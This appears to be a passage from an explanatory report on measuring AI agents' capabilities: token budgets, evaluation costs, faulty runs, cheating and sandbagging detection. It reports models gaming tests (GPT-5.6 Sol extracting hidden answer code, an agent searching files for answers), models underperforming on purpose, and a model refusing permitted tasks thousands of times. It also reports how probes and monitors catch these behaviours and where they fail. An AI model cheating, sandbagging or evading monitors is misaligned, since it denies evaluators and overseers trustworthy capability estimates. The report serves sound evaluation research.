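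The token budget also affects estimates of time horizons. On AISI's cyber tasks, the length of task that the best models complete 80% of the time rises from about 2 hours to 14 when the budget increases from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. The trend over the past year is also about 60% steeper at the larger budget. The 14-hour estimate is probably less reliable than the 2-hour one, because agents with more tokens fail less often, which leaves fewer failures from which to estimate a limit. In a July 2026 note on ways to measure agents, METR quotes AISI as saying that without the 2.5-million-token cap, the models succeeded too often for it to calculate a time horizon. A tight budget can therefore keep a test useful for ranking models, even though it understates what they can do.

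According to METR's note, a single score at a reasonable budget is enough, without a curve, if extra spending barely changes the score. If the score keeps rising, evaluators need a measure that reflects this, such as the "expenditure horizon", the largest budget at which an agent still does at least as well as a human with the same budget.

METR points out that an agent expecting a short run may choose a different strategy from one expecting a long run. McFadyen and colleagues took their low-budget scores from the early part of long runs, so they may have understated what an agent could do if told it had only 1 million tokens. That would exaggerate the benefit of a larger budget.

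### The cost of a full curve

A single long run is affordable, but repeating runs across many tasks is expensive. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive less than $60, while a few of Irregular's hardest challenges approached $100 per run. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling*, by Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues, describes a full evaluation as five runs on each of 107 tasks with a 50-million-token budget. At $10 a run, that would cost about $5,350 per model, excluding staff and tests of a second scaffold.

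Irregular proposes that evaluators look at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose ten attempts at $2 each produce one success, ten at $6 produce five, and ten at $10 produce six. The cost per success falls from $20 to $12 and then rises to about $17. The $6 budget is the most economical, but a determined attacker might pay $10 per attempt to get the extra success. The most economical budget is therefore a sensible guide to what ordinary users will find worthwhile but a poor guide to the upper limit of the model's capabilities.

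Evaluators can save money by stopping early or by extrapolating. AISI has released optstop, a tool that ends testing where an estimate is already precise or stable and continues where it is uncertain. Jorgensen and colleagues could tell successive generations of models apart from just 20 runs of at most 1 million tokens each, less than a thousandth of the full evaluation's maximum. But they also found that it is hard to predict from limited data or older models which new tasks a new model will solve, so evaluators still need the long runs to find out.

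## Whether a score can be trusted: faulty runs, shortcuts and sandbagging

Evaluators can misread a run even when the agent has a good scaffold and a large token budget. The resulting estimate of its capabilities may be too high or too low, depending on what went wrong.

| What happened | Effect on the capability estimate | Available check |
|---|---|---|
| A tool failed, or the model refused the task | Too low | Read the logs, fix the fault and run the test again |
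| The agent took a shortcut | Too high | Search the successful runs for cheating |
| The model deliberately underperformed | Too low | Monitor its reasoning or activations, or train it on correct examples |

### Runs that broke

Black and colleagues' Standard requires developers to read a frontier model's logs and look for tool faults and API errors (failures in the connection to the servers that run the model). It also recommends, but does not require, that the logs show clearly what the agent decided and did, even though the required check depends on this.

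Developers make this check once, before submitting the test, and usually on one model. A later model may handle the same tools badly or refuse the same instructions. In its October 2025 transcript study, UK AISI found large differences of this sort between models. It gave nine models ten attempts at each of 71 cyber tasks, which produced the 6,390 transcripts. The models came from two unnamed developers and dated from February 2024 to May 2025. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once.

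One model, B4, did not engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. Those transcripts ran to about 800 messages each, and 95% of the model's messages in them were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". B4 usually sent the refusal through the answer-submission tool, which it called 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring program treated each refusal as a wrong answer. AISI concluded that it could not say whether B4 could solve tasks it had never tried.

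How much refusals lower a score depends on whether they are scattered across attempts or concentrated on particular tasks. Suppose a model solves a task in 30% of the attempts it doesn't refuse. If it refuses 30% of attempts at random, its success rate drops to 21%, but its chance of solving the task at least once in ten attempts drops only from 97% to 91%. If it instead refuses all ten attempts at a task, it scores 0 on that task by both measures.

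Other failures were harder to classify. Some models worked for a while and then stopped, declaring the task impossible or asking the user for help. On ten unsolved tasks, three of developer B's older models did something like this in 20% to 60% of their messages. The same three called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages. Whenever a message had no tool call, the scaffold inserted a prompt to continue, which used up tokens and cluttered the conversation. AISI thought different prompts might have increased tool use. But a model may also stop calling tools because it can't find a way forward, so some of these failures probably reflect the limits of the models' ability.

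Even runs with a high score can be faulty. A warning about the developer's usage policy appeared in 31% of the transcripts from B5, developer B's newest model, so its score of 55% may be an underestimate. Developer A's reasoning models hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to "high".

AISI found these problems by reading a sample of failed runs, counting messages and tool calls, searching for key phrases and asking a language model to label individual messages. B4's transcripts were unusually long, which was enough to raise suspicion. AISI found no very short transcripts, which could have exposed lucky guesses or a broken scorer. Labelling 90 transcripts for one behaviour cost about £30. At that rate, labelling all 6,390 would have cost about £2,100. AISI labelled only a subset and confirmed the labels with spot checks.

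The study shows that faults can undermine a claim about capability. AISI did not fix the faults and repeat the runs, so nobody knows how many more tasks B4 would have solved without them. It recommends that evaluators publish the results of such checks alongside their scores.

### Shortcuts

A fault can also lead an agent to look for a shortcut. In the sandbagging update, UK AISI describes an agent attempting a RepliBench task that required it to create a virtual machine in the cloud and connect to it. After the connection timed out repeatedly, the agent explored its environment, found the files that simulated the web, realised that it was in a test and searched the files for the answer. It didn't find the answer, but if it had, the scorer could have credited it with a skill it had not shown.

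In June 2026, METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon but couldn't get a usable measurement because the model cheated (METR, 2026). METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with its ReAct agent.

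| Treatment of detected cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | None given |

Suppose an agent attempts a task ten times, solves it honestly four times, cheats three times and fails three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if evaluators discard the cheated attempts, and 70% if cheating counts as success. The agent might have solved the task honestly in some of the attempts where it cheated, so 40% may be too low. But 70% includes three solutions it never produced. Discarding the cheated attempts gives a figure in between, but it removed all of METR's data on several of the long tasks that mattered most, which is why the interval is so wide.

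METR normally counts cheating as failure. On that basis, GPT-5.6 Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. Counting cheating as success would have put it far ahead of Opus 4.6. METR considers none of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. OpenAI had to approve METR's post before publication, but METR says OpenAI was checking for confidential information and the review did not change METR's conclusions.

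The Standard does little to prevent this kind of overestimate. Its log check and its advice on robustness both target underestimates. Black and colleagues do not ask anyone to check whether a successful agent actually did the task, and a developer looking for crashes has little reason to open the log of a successful run. Unit tests of the scorer help, but only against tricks the developer has thought of.

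Reading successful runs as well would catch some shortcuts, but under METR's standard rule, any cheating that evaluators miss still counts as success. METR also warns that if future models show less bad behaviour, they may have learned to evade detection. METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the wording of a task affect how often models cheat, so evaluators can also reduce cheating by changing them.

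### What the sandbagging update tested

In the July 2025 update, UK AISI asked whether evaluators can detect sandbagging with few resources when a model is known to be doing it. The team instructed open models from Meta to underperform and compared two ways of catching them. One used a second language model to read the first model's written reasoning and answer. The other used a probe, a simple classifier that reads the first model's activations, which are the numbers that model computes internally as it processes text.

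The team trained the probe on true and false statements, presented as if the model were playing an honest or a dishonest person. It used logistic regression, which turns activations into a probability:

probability of dishonesty = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, and w and b are weights learned from the examples. None of the examples involved underperforming on a test, so the team was relying on sandbagging to produce activations similar to those of other dishonesty.

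The probe did very well with a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, on simple, mostly multiple-choice questions. The language-model monitor did worse as questions got harder. It seemed to catch sandbagging by spotting wrong answers, which works only if the monitor can answer the questions correctly. Evaluators care most about questions that earlier models could not answer, so a trusted older model would be a poor monitor on those questions.

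The team then tested the larger Llama-3.3-70B on 78 capture-the-flag tasks. The model scored 46% under ordinary instructions and 26% when told to do badly. The team compared the detectors by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen sandbagging run as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. Guessing would give 50%. The monitor reached 74% and the probe 97% to 99%.

An evaluator also needs a threshold for separating honest runs from suspicious ones, and a high AUROC does not provide one. With a threshold set on ordinary chat, the probe caught 15 of the 17 sandbagging runs (88%) and wrongly flagged 2% of the honest ones. The team called its way of setting the threshold "relatively unprincipled". Because there were so few sandbagging runs, the true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 66% to 97%.

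Even the 17 cases may not all be sandbagging. The team labelled a run as sandbagging if the model passed under ordinary instructions and failed when told to do badly. A model that passes less than half the time will sometimes produce that pattern by chance.

Probes were less reliable on models the team had trained to underperform than on models it had instructed to do so, though the decline varied by model. The team said it had no theory of why success at detecting prompted sandbagging should carry over to other kinds. It asked readers to treat the post as lab notes, and the small samples are another reason to do so.

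### What the probe detects

In the comments on the update, a reader argued that prompted models are a poor test of a probe, because the instruction to underperform leaves traces in the activations and the probe may be detecting the instruction rather than any thinking about sandbagging. A team member replied that they were fairly confident the probe captured something like lying or wrongness, because they had trained it on unrelated statements and experimented with it at length. The reader doubted that the evidence justified this confidence. The team member agreed that the evidence was not strong and said the question might deserve further work.

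Someone in the discussion suggested training a model to ignore the instruction and answer honestly. If the probe still raised an alarm, it would be detecting the instruction.

The team member's reply leaves a second problem: a model can give a wrong answer without intending to deceive. Another commenter pointed out that a probe that responds to both wrong answers and deceptive intent would give noisy results. Some of the team's false alarms fit this explanation. The probe reacted when an honest model, after many failed attempts, wrote code it probably knew was wrong. It also reacted to mentions of a file described as "incorrectly redacted".

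This is a serious weakness for a capability estimate, because evaluators want to distinguish a model that cannot repair the temperature program from one that can but won't. Both produce wrong code, and a probe that detects wrongness may flag both. Later research has not resolved the problem. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, a November 2026 paper, cites evidence that probes vary between models and generalise poorly across types of deception.

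Multiple-choice tests allow a check for sandbagging that needs no access to activations. On 100 questions with four options each, random guessing should get about 25 right, with a standard deviation of about 4. A model that gets only 10 right is almost certainly recognising the correct answers and avoiding them. Both Llama models scored well below chance when told to underperform on such questions. But in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), small models told to underperform tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the right answer, which may keep their scores from falling below chance. The check is also useless for most agent tasks, because guessing already scores close to 0.

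### The auditing game

Six of the update's nine authors, but not Cooney, worked on a harder trial, *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). The trial had two teams of researchers. One team prepared five models, two of which underperformed on at least one test unless their input contained a hidden trigger. The other had to work out which models were sandbagging, and on what.

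The testers could not reliably tell which models were sandbagging. After 160 person-hours with transcripts, prompts and probes, they had classified only one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three honest models and were confident that one of the two sandbagging models was the only one fit for release. With another 80 person-hours and permission to train the models, they got two of the five right. Tossing a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average. Taylor and colleagues acknowledge that five models and one team of testers are too few to estimate a detection rate, but an evaluator could not have relied on these verdicts.

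The game's results on recovering a hidden capability were more encouraging. Training a sandbagging model on a single correct example from the test restored its full performance every time. Honest models sometimes improved too, so an improvement did not prove that a model had been sandbagging. Evaluators who only want to know what a model can do don't need to know whether it was sandbagging. If training on one example raises a model's success rate from 20% to 50%, the higher figure is the better estimate of its capability, whatever caused the lower one.

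They may still want to know the cause, because sandbagging could be a sign of other deceptive behaviour, as UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* explains. The institute also warns that training may be impractical for open-ended tasks, where a perfect example is hard to produce. In the game, the examples came from a stronger model, but human experts would have to write them for the most capable model in existence. The institute adds that outside testers often cannot train the models they test.

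The restored scores may also overstate how well the method works. Taylor and colleagues caution that abilities may be easier to recover in models trained to underperform in response to a trigger than in models that underperform in pursuit of a goal. Detection could be easier in real cases, though, because a model that has to reason about when to fail may reveal its plan in writing.

### Looking for spontaneous cases

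All of these experiments used models that researchers had made to underperform. The update also reports a search for unprompted sandbagging in 2,700 transcripts of AISI's agent tests from January to March 2025. Claude Sonnet 4, used as a monitor, flagged 12 possible cases, but reviewers read all 12 and judged them false alarms. The reviewers confirmed three refusals and two cases in which a model recognised that it was being tested.

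The monitor caught 84% of the sandbagging in roughly 100 fabricated transcripts. If one in 500 of the real transcripts had contained equally visible sandbagging, the monitor would have had about a 99% chance of catching at least one case. But the team had told the models in the fabricated runs to leave notes about their deliberate mistakes. The search is therefore good evidence that open sandbagging was rare or absent, and much weaker evidence that no model sandbagged while keeping its intentions out of its written reasoning. The team thought current models were probably not reliable enough to hide their intentions this way, but could not rule it out.

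In its December 2025 Trends Report, UK AISI concluded that some models can sandbag when prompted, but that there was not yet evidence that they attempt it spontaneously. It added that similar searches outside the institute had found no sign of sandbagging in the reasoning of models released that year.

Whether a model had already sandbagged spontaneously depends on how "spontaneous" is defined. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites a 2024 study by Meinke and colleagues as evidence that some models scheme spontaneously, including by underperforming. Taylor and colleagues cite the same study for scheming "in crafted scenarios". Underperformance in a scenario designed to tempt a model shows that the model will sandbag under some conditions, but not that it has distorted an ordinary capability test.

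No spontaneous case of sandbagging in a real capability test appears to have been reported since the Trends Report. *Propensities Please* (October 2026) tests whether models underperform when they believe they are taking a dangerous-capability test. The researchers supply the motive by telling the model that a high score would lead to modifications that stop it from helping users, so the results concern a model's propensity to sandbag under those conditions.

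*Propensities Please* also points to the difficulty of identifying sandbagging when a model's true capability is unknown, since sandbagging is a shortfall from that capability. The researchers avoided this problem by using only questions the same model had already answered correctly under ordinary conditions. Evaluators who test a new model for a dangerous skill may have no such earlier results.
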